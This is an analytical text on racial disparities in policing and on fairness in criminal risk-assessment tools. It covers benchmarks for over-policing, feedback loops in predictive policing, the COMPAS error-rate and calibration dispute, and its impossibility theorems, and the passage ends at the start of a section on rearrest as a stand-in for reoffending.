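Black people were about 8% of Seattle's population and 57% of those arrested there for drug crimes in 1999. The sociologist Katherine Beckett spent several years looking for a better benchmark than population. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) examined arrests for delivering drugs and found that 64% of the people arrested were Black. Beckett updated the work in *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (2008), which the American Civil Liberties Union and a public defender's office commissioned for a lawsuit challenging the city's drug enforcement.

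For the update, trained observers watched two open-air drug markets for 58 hours in 2007, in randomly chosen two-hour blocks, and noted the apparent race of everyone who handed over drugs. Beckett compared their notes with four months of police reports from 2005 and 2006. She counted only arrests that came from deliberate drug enforcement, such as undercover purchases, and left out marijuana.

Her percentages for the downtown market work out to 68 Black and 101 white people among the 204 observed deliverers, and 64 Black and 7 white people among the 75 arrested. Dividing arrests by observed deliverers gives 64/68 = 0.94 for Black deliverers and 7/101 = 0.07 for white deliverers, a ratio of 13.6. The ratio is meaningful as long as the sample is representative, but the two figures are not probabilities of arrest, because the observers saw only a small sample of the deals.

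The ratio is also fragile because it rests on seven white arrests, and seven more would have cut it roughly in half. Beckett's second benchmark was a survey that asked needle-exchange clients the race of their last drug supplier. It put the Black share of downtown deliveries at 12%, which would raise the ratio to about 39. She preferred the observers' figure because the survey missed people who smoke crack cocaine but do not inject drugs.

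Other criminologists thought 911 calls were a better benchmark. Between 2004 and 2007, callers who reported drug activity downtown described 63.9% of suspects as Black, and 65.4% of the people arrested there on drug charges were Black. By this measure there was almost no disparity. *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024) notes that the disparity researchers find changes greatly depending on whether they use needle-exchange surveys or citizens' calls. But the choice of benchmark accounts for only about half of the disagreement in Seattle. The two sides also counted different arrests, since the 911 comparison covered every arrest with a drug charge, including simple possession. Combining each set of arrests with each benchmark gives four Black-to-white ratios for downtown.

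| Benchmark | Deliberate delivery arrests | All drug arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries that observers saw | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Suspects whom 911 callers described | 3.8 | 1.1 |

The areas and dates do not match exactly, so the two mixed figures are rough. They suggest that police over-policed Black people in deliberate operations against dealers whichever benchmark is used, though perhaps by a factor of four rather than fourteen.

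Calls to police are also a doubtful measure of offending. Beckett pointed to research showing that people perceive more crime in a neighbourhood when more young Black men live there, whatever the crime rate. In one Seattle case, callers reported a large group of Black teenagers smoking crack, and officers found a few youths, some smoking cigarettes. Calls are better evidence of where residents want police to go. Even by that measure, drug arrests were disproportionately high downtown, which had 4.5% of the city's drug calls and 11.4% of its drug arrests.

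Beckett attributed most of the disparity to a focus on crack. Nearly three-quarters of the delivery arrests in her sample involved crack, and 73% of the people arrested for delivering it were Black. For other serious drugs, the Black share was below 20%. Crack was not the most widely used drug in Seattle, and the people arrested with it were the least likely to be carrying weapons. She concluded that the focus was not race-neutral. Her data cannot show whether police focused on crack and arrested mostly Black people as a result, or focused on Black people and made mostly crack arrests as a result, but the person arrested gets the same record in both cases.

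Beckett's report also describes a study based on Seattle teenagers' own accounts of selling drugs. Black teenagers sold drugs at 1.9 times the rate of white teenagers, but police and others referred them to juvenile court for it at 18.8 times the rate. Comparisons between cities also suggest that differences in offending don't fully explain the disparity. In 2000, the Black drug arrest rate was 1.2 times the white rate in Detroit and 10.2 times in Seattle, but racial differences in drug offending are unlikely to vary that much between cities.

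### Speeding and where patrols go

Speeding is one of the few offences that researchers can measure without relying on police, victims or the offenders' own accounts. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses phone-based driving records for about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities. For each police beat, it calculates the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit. This share had almost no correlation (0.04) with the percentage of residents who were not white.

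They then compared the driving data with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. Leaving out the terms for speeding and for city and year, their model is

expected stops = driving time × *e*^(*βr*)

where *r* is the non-white share of a beat's residents and *β* is a number estimated for each city. Moving from a beat that is 25% non-white to one that is 75% non-white multiplies the expected stops by *e*^(*β*/2). In Mesa, Arizona, *β* was 2.16, so the second beat would have about 2.9 times as many stops for the same driving. In Houston, *β* was −1.18, and the second beat would have about 45% fewer. The average across the ten cities was 0.34, or roughly 20% more stops in the less white beat.

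Much of the variation between cities probably comes from how concentrated the stops are. Areas with 10% of a city's residents had between 56% and 76% of its speeding stops, so a department that concentrates on a few roads can produce a large disparity in either direction. The driving and enforcement data are imperfectly matched, since the Mesa stops date from 2014 to 2016 and the phone data from 2019 and early 2020. When Cai and colleagues looked at all traffic stops, they found more in less white beats in all ten cities, but they had no measure of the underlying violations for this comparison.

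Because the phone data were anonymous, Cai and colleagues could compare neighbourhoods but not drivers. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares drivers directly, using location records for 222,838 rideshare drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, differences in repeat speeding or accidents do not explain the disparity, and the results may not hold for other drivers.

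These gaps are much smaller than the one for drug dealing in downtown Seattle. One likely reason is that officers have less discretion when a radar gun measures a driver's speed than when a drug squad chooses which drugs, corners and sellers to pursue.

Researchers can also measure over-policing by tracking where officers spend their time. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, the economist M. Keith Chen and colleagues followed the phones of more than 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. The officers spent more time in Black neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for population density, income and crime. The extra time was associated with roughly half of the racial disparity in arrests, which suggests that much over-policing happens before any officer decides whom to stop.

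### Searches that find nothing

Another approach avoids the benchmark by looking at the results of searches after a stop. If officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, a larger share of the searches of Black drivers should find nothing. The share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband is called the hit rate, and a lower hit rate for one group is the usual sign that officers require less suspicion to search its members.

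Comparing how often searches of each racial group find contraband can give a misleading sign of discrimination. Suppose officers search anyone who seems to have at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, whatever their race. Among the white drivers they search, 100 have a 25% chance and 100 have a 75% chance, so the hit rate is 50%. Among the Black drivers they search, 300 have a 25% chance and 100 have a 75% chance, so the hit rate is 37.5%. The lower hit rate for Black drivers would indicate discrimination under this test, even though officers applied the same rule to everyone.

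Comparing hit rates can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers only if they have more than a 40% chance of carrying contraband, but search Black drivers above a 20% chance. If every white driver they search has a 50% chance, and the Black drivers they search are split evenly between 25% and 75%, both hit rates are 50%. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The hit rate averages over everyone officers search, but discrimination concerns the people just above the threshold.

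Pierson and colleagues used search rates and hit rates to estimate how suspicious officers must be before they search a driver, and found evidence that this threshold was lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. The estimate requires assumptions about how suspicion varies within each group, because nobody records how suspicious a driver looked. It also covers only drivers police had already stopped. If officers stop Black drivers for trivial reasons but search them by the same standard as everyone else, the test will not detect the discrimination in the stops.

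### Stops before and after dark

In 2006, the economist Jeffrey Grogger and the statistician Greg Ridgeway introduced the "veil of darkness" test to study the stop itself. It relies on the fact that officers find it harder to see a driver's race at night. The test compares stops at the same time of day in light and in darkness, because different people are on the road at different hours. At half past six in the evening, for example, it is light in June and dark in December, but the people driving home are much the same. If Black drivers make up 30% of stops at that hour in the light and 25% in the dark, the odds that a stopped driver is Black are 29% higher in daylight.

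Pierson's group ran this test in a larger version of their study, published in 2020, which covered nearly 100 million stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. They compared stops at the same time of day and left out the half hour or so after sunset, when it is neither light nor dark. Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, which suggests that officers were using race when they could see it.

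The test probably understates this kind of bias, because street lights can show drivers' faces after dark, and the make of a car or the neighbourhood can hint at the driver's race. Seasonal changes in traffic could push the result either way. The test also measures bias among officers, which is only part of over-policing. A department can easily pass it while keeping twice as many patrol cars as it needs in a Black neighbourhood, day and night.

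### Too much enforcement and too little protection

Sociologists have two theories about how police treat Black neighbourhoods, with opposite predictions. According to the minority threat theory, white majorities see a growing Black population as a danger to their position and respond with more policing, so places with more Black residents should have more officers and more arrests. According to the benign neglect theory, officials care less about crimes with Black victims, especially in segregated areas where the offenders are also Black, so those areas should have fewer police and fewer arrests per crime.

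Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, describe the evidence on police force size and arrest rates as mixed. Cities with larger Black populations tend to have larger police forces. But Kent and Jacobs found smaller forces in the most segregated of these cities, while Stults and Baumer found that forces grew with segregation. Some studies found that police make arrests in a smaller share of homicides in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest rates for violent crime where more of the offenders were Black.

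The theories conflict less if they apply to different crimes. Police go looking for drug offences, but they usually learn of an assault from someone else and then have to work to solve it. Two hypothetical neighbourhoods with 10,000 residents each can illustrate the difference.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drug arrests | 100 | 20 |
| Drug arrests per 100 offences | 10 | 2 |
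| Serious assaults | 100 | 20 |
| Assault arrests | 30 | 12 |
| Assault arrests per 100 offences | 30 | 60 |
| All arrests | 130 | 32 |

A drug offence is five times as likely to end in an arrest in Eastside as in Westside, while an assault is half as likely to. Eastside is over-policed for drugs and under-protected from violence. Its overall arrest rate, four times Westside's, reveals only the first of these problems. In Eastside 70 attackers escaped arrest, compared with 8 in Westside, yet Eastside's arrest rate for assault is 2.5 times as high per resident, which can be mistaken for tough enforcement. Residents of a place like Eastside can complain about police harassment and ask for more police without contradicting themselves, much as James Forman's account of Washington describes.

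In this example, two drug arrests represent about 20 offences in the more heavily policed Eastside and about 100 in Westside, but a risk-assessment tool gives both records the same points. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, conclude more generally that people in heavily policed areas build up the same record with fewer offences.

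### Patrols that follow their own records

Over-policing can sustain itself if departments use past records to decide where to patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The department has ten patrols, and each finds five offences a week wherever it goes. If commanders divide the patrols in proportion to the records, six patrols add 30 offences and four add 20. The totals become 90 and 60, and the split stays at 60–40 for as long as they do this. If commanders instead send all ten patrols to the neighbourhood with more records, the totals after four weeks are 260 and 40.

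Kristian Lum and William Isaac made this concern famous in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They took a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecast where crime would occur, and ran it on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They also used a national survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly sent police to mostly Black and Hispanic areas that already had many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those places rose further.

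This was a simulation, and no police department had used the program in that way. PredPol's makers objected that they did not forecast drug crime and relied on offences that victims report, such as burglary. The 20% figure was an assumption, and a survey of drug use is weak evidence of where people sell drugs. The simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur with this kind of data, but it does not measure how often one does.

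In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that if police count only the offences they discover themselves, even patrols assigned in proportion to recorded crime will eventually concentrate almost entirely in whichever area has slightly more crime. Reports from the public weaken this effect but don't remove it. The researchers proposed giving less weight to offences found where police were already likely to be, which largely corrected the problem in their simulations.

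The best field test was in Los Angeles, where police followed the algorithm's map on randomly chosen days and a human analyst's map on the others. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. The finding is fairly narrow, though, because it only compares the algorithm with analysts who were working from the same history of recorded crime.

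Relying on victims' reports does not fully solve the problem either. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated a forecasting system for Bogotá, using survey data on how often victims in each district report crimes. Districts where victims seldom called the police looked safer than they were, so the system sent patrols to places with less crime but more reporting.

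## Unequal error rates and calibration in the COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS erred in different ways for Black and white defendants. Its article *Machine Bias* opens with two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS rated her high risk. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white and had already been to prison for armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools, and COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

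Any imperfect tool will produce pairs like this, in every combination of races. The case against COMPAS therefore depends on how many such mistakes it made across the whole county.

### ProPublica's count

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and the match was wrong in about 4% of the cases they checked. They took each person's race from the sheriff's office's records.

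ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The two-year period came from the guide published by Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, they draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores. The analysis covered 7,214 people with enough follow-up, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

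| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate is the share labelled high risk among people who did not have the predicted outcome. For COMPAS, it was 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who did have the outcome. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. When COMPAS made errors, it thus tended to rate Black defendants' risk too high and white defendants' risk too low.

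The result held when only scores of 8 to 10, and not medium scores, counted as higher risk. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This gap was smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. The separate COMPAS score for violent crime had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

ProPublica took the approach from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had found a similar pattern in another tool among 532 men in a work-release programme. ProPublica used a larger sample, examined a tool that courts were using before trial, and published a data set that hundreds of researchers could download.

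Its other headline number, that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, is less solid. It comes from a model that adjusted for age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and later arrests. The figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, whose modelled chance of a higher-risk score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With ten prior offences, the chances become 76% and 84%, so the Black defendant is only 10% more likely to get a higher-risk score. The model also groups ages into three bands, so some of the gap may be due to age. Causal reanalyses in 2025 and 2026 have again examined what race itself contributes.

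### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, now called Equivant, published its defence in July 2016. According to Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, its main objection was that the journalists' statistics did not account for the different base rates of Black and white defendants.

Northpointe used the same table but grouped defendants by their COMPAS label and looked at what they went on to do, whereas ProPublica had grouped them by what they did and looked at their labels. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher risk who go on to have the predicted outcome. In Broward County it was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). A judge who saw the higher-risk label could therefore draw much the same conclusion about a defendant of either race. Statisticians call equal PPVs predictive parity.

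A related property is calibration, which holds when people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. If *Y* = 1 stands for a new arrest, *S* for the score and *R* for race, calibration requires that for every score *s*

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = Black) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = white)

Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp tested this in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) and found that COMPAS passed. Lowenkamp was not neutral, since he had helped build the Public Safety Assessment, but later researchers with no such connection reached the same result. A tool can be calibrated and still lack predictive parity, because the PPV is an average over everyone above the cut-off. If Black defendants above the cut-off mostly had scores of 9 and 10 and white defendants mostly had 5 and 6, their PPVs would differ even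 if each score corresponded to the same risk in both groups.

Calibration in Broward County was close but not exact. Among people labelled low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. Black defendants had a higher rearrest rate under either label, so by this standard COMPAS slightly underestimated their risk, if an arrest is equally good evidence of a crime in both groups.

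### An error in the data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their score and found a serious mistake in ProPublica's files that researchers had missed for three years. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had kept such people in the data if they were arrested again but dropped them if they were not.

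This left 998 people in the file who should have been excluded, all of whom had new arrests. Removing them changes some statistics considerably and others hardly at all.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

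Correcting the error could not change the false positive rate, which involves only people without a new arrest, because ProPublica had handled them correctly. The false negative rate barely changed because the 998 had much the same mix of scores as the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's case, since the gap between the two PPVs grows from four points to six. Northpointe, in its own defence, and Flores and his colleagues had also used the flawed file without noticing the problem. On the corrected figures, about half of the white defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years.

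### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's defence follow from one identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are a group's false positive and false negative rates, PPV is its positive predictive value, and *p* is its base rate, here the share of its members with a new arrest.

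The identity follows from counting the false positives in a group of *N* people. Of these people, *Np* have a new arrest, and the tool labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. These true positives are a share PPV of everyone labeled high risk, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, or *Np*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing this total by the *N*(1 − *p*) people without a new arrest gives the formula for the false positive rate.

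Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (so that PPV is 60%) | 500 | 400 |
| False positives | 200 | 160 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 600 |
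| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each. But among people who would not be arrested, those in group A are 1.5 times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in group B.

The identity means that the groups must differ on some measure, but it doesn't determine which one. This tool could have a false positive rate of 27% in both groups, with the same PPV, if it missed 60% of future arrests in group A instead of 40%. In practice, a tool with one cut-off for everyone tends to catch a larger share of future arrests in the group with the higher base rate, because more of that group scores above the cut-off. This happened in Broward County, where the Black false positive rate in ProPublica's original data was 1.91 times the white one. Three factors multiply to give that ratio. The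 odds *p*/(1 − *p*) were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, COMPAS caught 1.38 times as large a share of their new arrests, and their slightly better PPV contributes a factor of 0.85.

Equalizing the error rates also has a drawback, because the same prediction can then be more reliable for one group than for another. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, imagine 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail. The tool has false positive and false negative rates of 40%, and 40% of its predictions of failure are wrong. They then imagine a group of men with twice as many failures and the same number of successes. The error rates are still 40%, but 25% of the predictions of failure are wrong, and 57% of the predictions of success. A parole board would therefore have to interpret the same prediction differently for men and women.

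Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, which covers scores that are probabilities and needs no cut-off. They set three conditions:

1. In each group, of the people who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
2. People who will have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
3. People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

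The core of the proof is short. Let *a* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and *b* the average score of people who will not. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, and therefore *b*/(1 − *a*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The other two conditions make *a* and *b* the same in both groups, so the left side of the last equation is also the same in both, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a tool that predicts everyone perfectly, because then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the division is impossible.

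Equal base rates and perfect prediction are thus the only exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data are close to one of these exceptions. The result holds for any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's private estimates, so abolishing the tools would make the conflict harder to see without removing it.

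### What an error-rate gap shows

Neither theorem determines which property a court should give up. Chouldechova gives a reason to care about error rates. If everyone labelled high risk gets one harsh penalty and everyone else gets one mild penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who would not have reoffended is the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. For example, if a higher-risk label meant 30 days in jail and a low-risk label meant release, the Broward rates imply that, among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants.

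The unequal error rates are clearly a racial disparity, and a harmful one. Whether they show that the tool is unfair is a separate question, and the philosopher Brian Hedden thinks they do not. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines that everyone is given a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for each coin whose labeled chance is above one half. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room each person is in.

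Room A has 12 people whose coins land heads 75% of the time and 8 whose coins land heads 12.5% of the time. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
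| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm satisfies calibration but violates the other ten statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers. He concludes that none of those ten can be necessary for fairness. They include predictive parity, so his argument undercuts part of Northpointe's defence as well as ProPublica's charge.

Room B has more errors because its coins all land heads about half the time, which makes them the hardest to predict. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, a problem called infra-marginality that also affects the hit rates of police searches. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes this as a deep statistical limitation of fairness criteria based on error rates.

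Over-policing makes the limitation worse. Suppose Broward police had arrested about 1,640 more Black people for trivial offences, and all of them had received low scores and had not been arrested again. The Black false positive rate would have dropped from 45% to 23%, the same as the white rate, even though COMPAS would have scored everyone else as before. The gap in false positive rates is therefore not a reliable measure of racism on its own, because it can shrink when police arrest more harmless Black people.

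A calibrated tool can still ignore information that separates low-risk people from high-risk people. Suppose half the residents of each race in a mostly Black district have a 10% chance of a new arrest and the other half have a 50% chance. A tool that ignored their records and scored them all at 30% would be calibrated. With a cut-off of 25%, it would mark everyone for detention, including the safer half, and a builder could arrange that on purpose. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that it is even necessary, because in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias.

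### The case for error rates

Several philosophers and lawyers have defended error rates against arguments like Hedden's. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman distinguishes what a judge should believe from what a judge should do. The PPV is relevant to belief because it gives the likelihood that a person with a given label will be arrested. But a decision to detain also requires weighing the harm of jailing someone harmless against the harm of releasing someone dangerous, and the two error rates show how a system balances these harms. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman treats a difference like this as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof. Her caution is justified because applying the same cut-off to two groups with different risks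 usually produces such a difference, even though it weighs the two harms the same way for everyone.

Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil argued in 2020 that innocent defendants facing similar charges should run the same risk of mistaken conviction. This argument extends naturally to detention before trial, where a Black defendant who would not have committed a crime if released seems entitled to the same protection from mistaken detention as a white one.

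Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues answered Hedden's coin example most directly in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). The label on each of Hedden's coins is a fact about that coin, whereas a risk score is based on other people in the old records who had a similar age and criminal history. Borden's high score came from what had happened to them. When such a prediction is wrong, she can complain that the tool treated her as typical of a group she may not resemble, which nobody in Hedden's rooms can do.

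That difference is real, but it doesn't quite justify the error-rate test. A white defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labels high risk has the same complaint as Borden. To make it a complaint about race, one has to explain why Black defendants more often resemble, on paper, the people who were arrested again. Policing, poverty and conduct may each be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the error rates how much each contributes. Hedden stresses that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects the facts that go into a score. He allows that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, either in the tool or in the society around it. That seems about right. An error-rate gap is a good reason to investigate a tool, but it isn't enough to settle whether the tool is unfair.

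### Chicago, Kentucky and New York

The Broward County findings come from one tool in one place. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, ran similar tests on the Public Safety Assessment's new-arrest scale in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and across Kentucky. She had records for about 36,000 released defendants in Cook County, 82% of them Black, and about 161,000 in Kentucky, 83% white. She counted scores of 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high, and treated only a high score as a prediction of arrest.

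| | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| New arrests, low risk | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| New arrests, medium risk | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| New arrests, high risk (PPV) | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| False negative rate | 83.7% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 69.5% |

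The two kinds of test give opposite results in Cook County. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, which suggests the tool is too harsh on them. But they also had more new arrests at every risk level, which suggests their scores are too low. The second inference assumes that Chicago police were equally likely to arrest Black and white people for the same conduct after release. The scale also ranked Black defendants little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.563.

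Kentucky is more revealing because the base rates for Black and white defendants were nearly equal. The theorems therefore require only a small gap in error rates, yet the false positive rate was still two-thirds higher for Black defendants. The scale rated 16.2% of Black defendants high risk, compared with 9.9% of white defendants. It slightly overestimated Black defendants' risk. If they had been arrested as often as white defendants at the same risk level, 12.1% would have had a new arrest, but only 11.1% did.

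An error of one percentage point is small, but this is the pattern one would expect if Black defendants in Kentucky had acquired longer criminal records for the same conduct, and it appears even when outcomes are measured by arrests. Hamilton's data cannot confirm that explanation, and because they have no fixed follow-up period, differences in how long cases lasted could account for some of the gap. Kentucky should have been a favorable place to test the tool, since its developers had worked on the final version there.

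Picard, Watkins and colleagues at the Center for Court Innovation, a New York non-profit, repeated ProPublica's analysis with their own tool in *Beyond the Algorithm*. They built a nine-factor formula from criminal history, the current charge, age and sex, and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. No court ever used the formula. It ranked defendants by risk about equally well within each racial group, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.74. The two-year rearrest rates were 43% for Black defendants, 34% for Hispanic defendants and 26% for white defendants. With the top two of five risk categories counted as high risk, the false positive rates were 23%, 17% and 10% respectively, much as one would expect from the theorems.

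Picard and colleagues then compared the share of each group that would be in jail under different policies.

| Who is detained | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Top risk category only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Top two categories, if the charge is a violent felony or domestic violence | 13% | 14% | 13% |

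Detaining only defendants in the top risk category reduces detention in every group and lowers the false positive rates to 10%, 7% and 3%. The gap between the rates for Black and white defendants shrinks from 13 percentage points to 7, but the ratio between them grows, as it did in Broward County under the stricter cut-off.

The policy in the last row is the main recommendation, and it appears to remove the disparity almost entirely. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The false positive rate for white defendants is 14% under this policy and 10% under the policy in the second row. Everyone detained under the recommended policy would also be detained under the second-row policy, so its false positive rate can't be higher. The 13% detention rate for white defendants also looks odd. Only 15% of them faced a charge of the required kind, so nearly all of that 15% would have to be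 in the top two risk categories, which held just 18% of white defendants overall. The recommendation may still be sound, but this row is weak evidence for it.

The other rows show how much depends on the policy. With the same formula and defendants, moving the cut-off changes the share of Black defendants in jail from 37% to 22%. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and the New York data support him to that extent.

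### *Ewert v. Canada*

All these comparisons need scores and outcomes for enough people in each group. The Supreme Court of Canada heard a case about tools for which nobody had made these comparisons. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess prisoners' psychopathy and their risk of violent or sexual offending. Psychologists had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that no one had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Indigenous people made up more than a quarter of federal prisoners and about 5% of Canadians.

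Ewert questioned whether the tools were valid, which is a more basic question than whether their error rates were equal. A tool is valid for a group if its scores track what they are supposed to measure in that group, and a tool can pass fairness tests without being valid. When two groups have the same base rate, giving everyone an identical score satisfies all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions but doesn't help a parole board distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Some of the tools Ewert challenged raised a further difficulty. The psychopathy checklist, for example, relies on an assessor's judgement of traits such as shallow emotion and lack of remorse, which people from different cultures may express differently. Arrest records alone would not be enough to establish whether the checklist measured the same thing in both groups.

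The lower courts disagreed about what each side had to prove. A trial judge sided with Ewert in 2015, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision because he had not shown that the tools gave false results for Indigenous prisoners. In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two on the main point. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The service had known of concerns about cultural bias since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether the concerns were justified.

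The judges did not find that the tools were biased, and they rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including his equality claim. They held that to keep using the tools, the service had to study whether the tools performed differently for Indigenous prisoners, and change or drop them if the results required it.

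## Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of COMPAS's errors mattered, but both used rearrest to determine who had reoffended. Label bias is the systematic error that arises when a recorded outcome, such as rearrest, differs from the outcome of interest, such as reoffending. The name comes from machine learning, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict.

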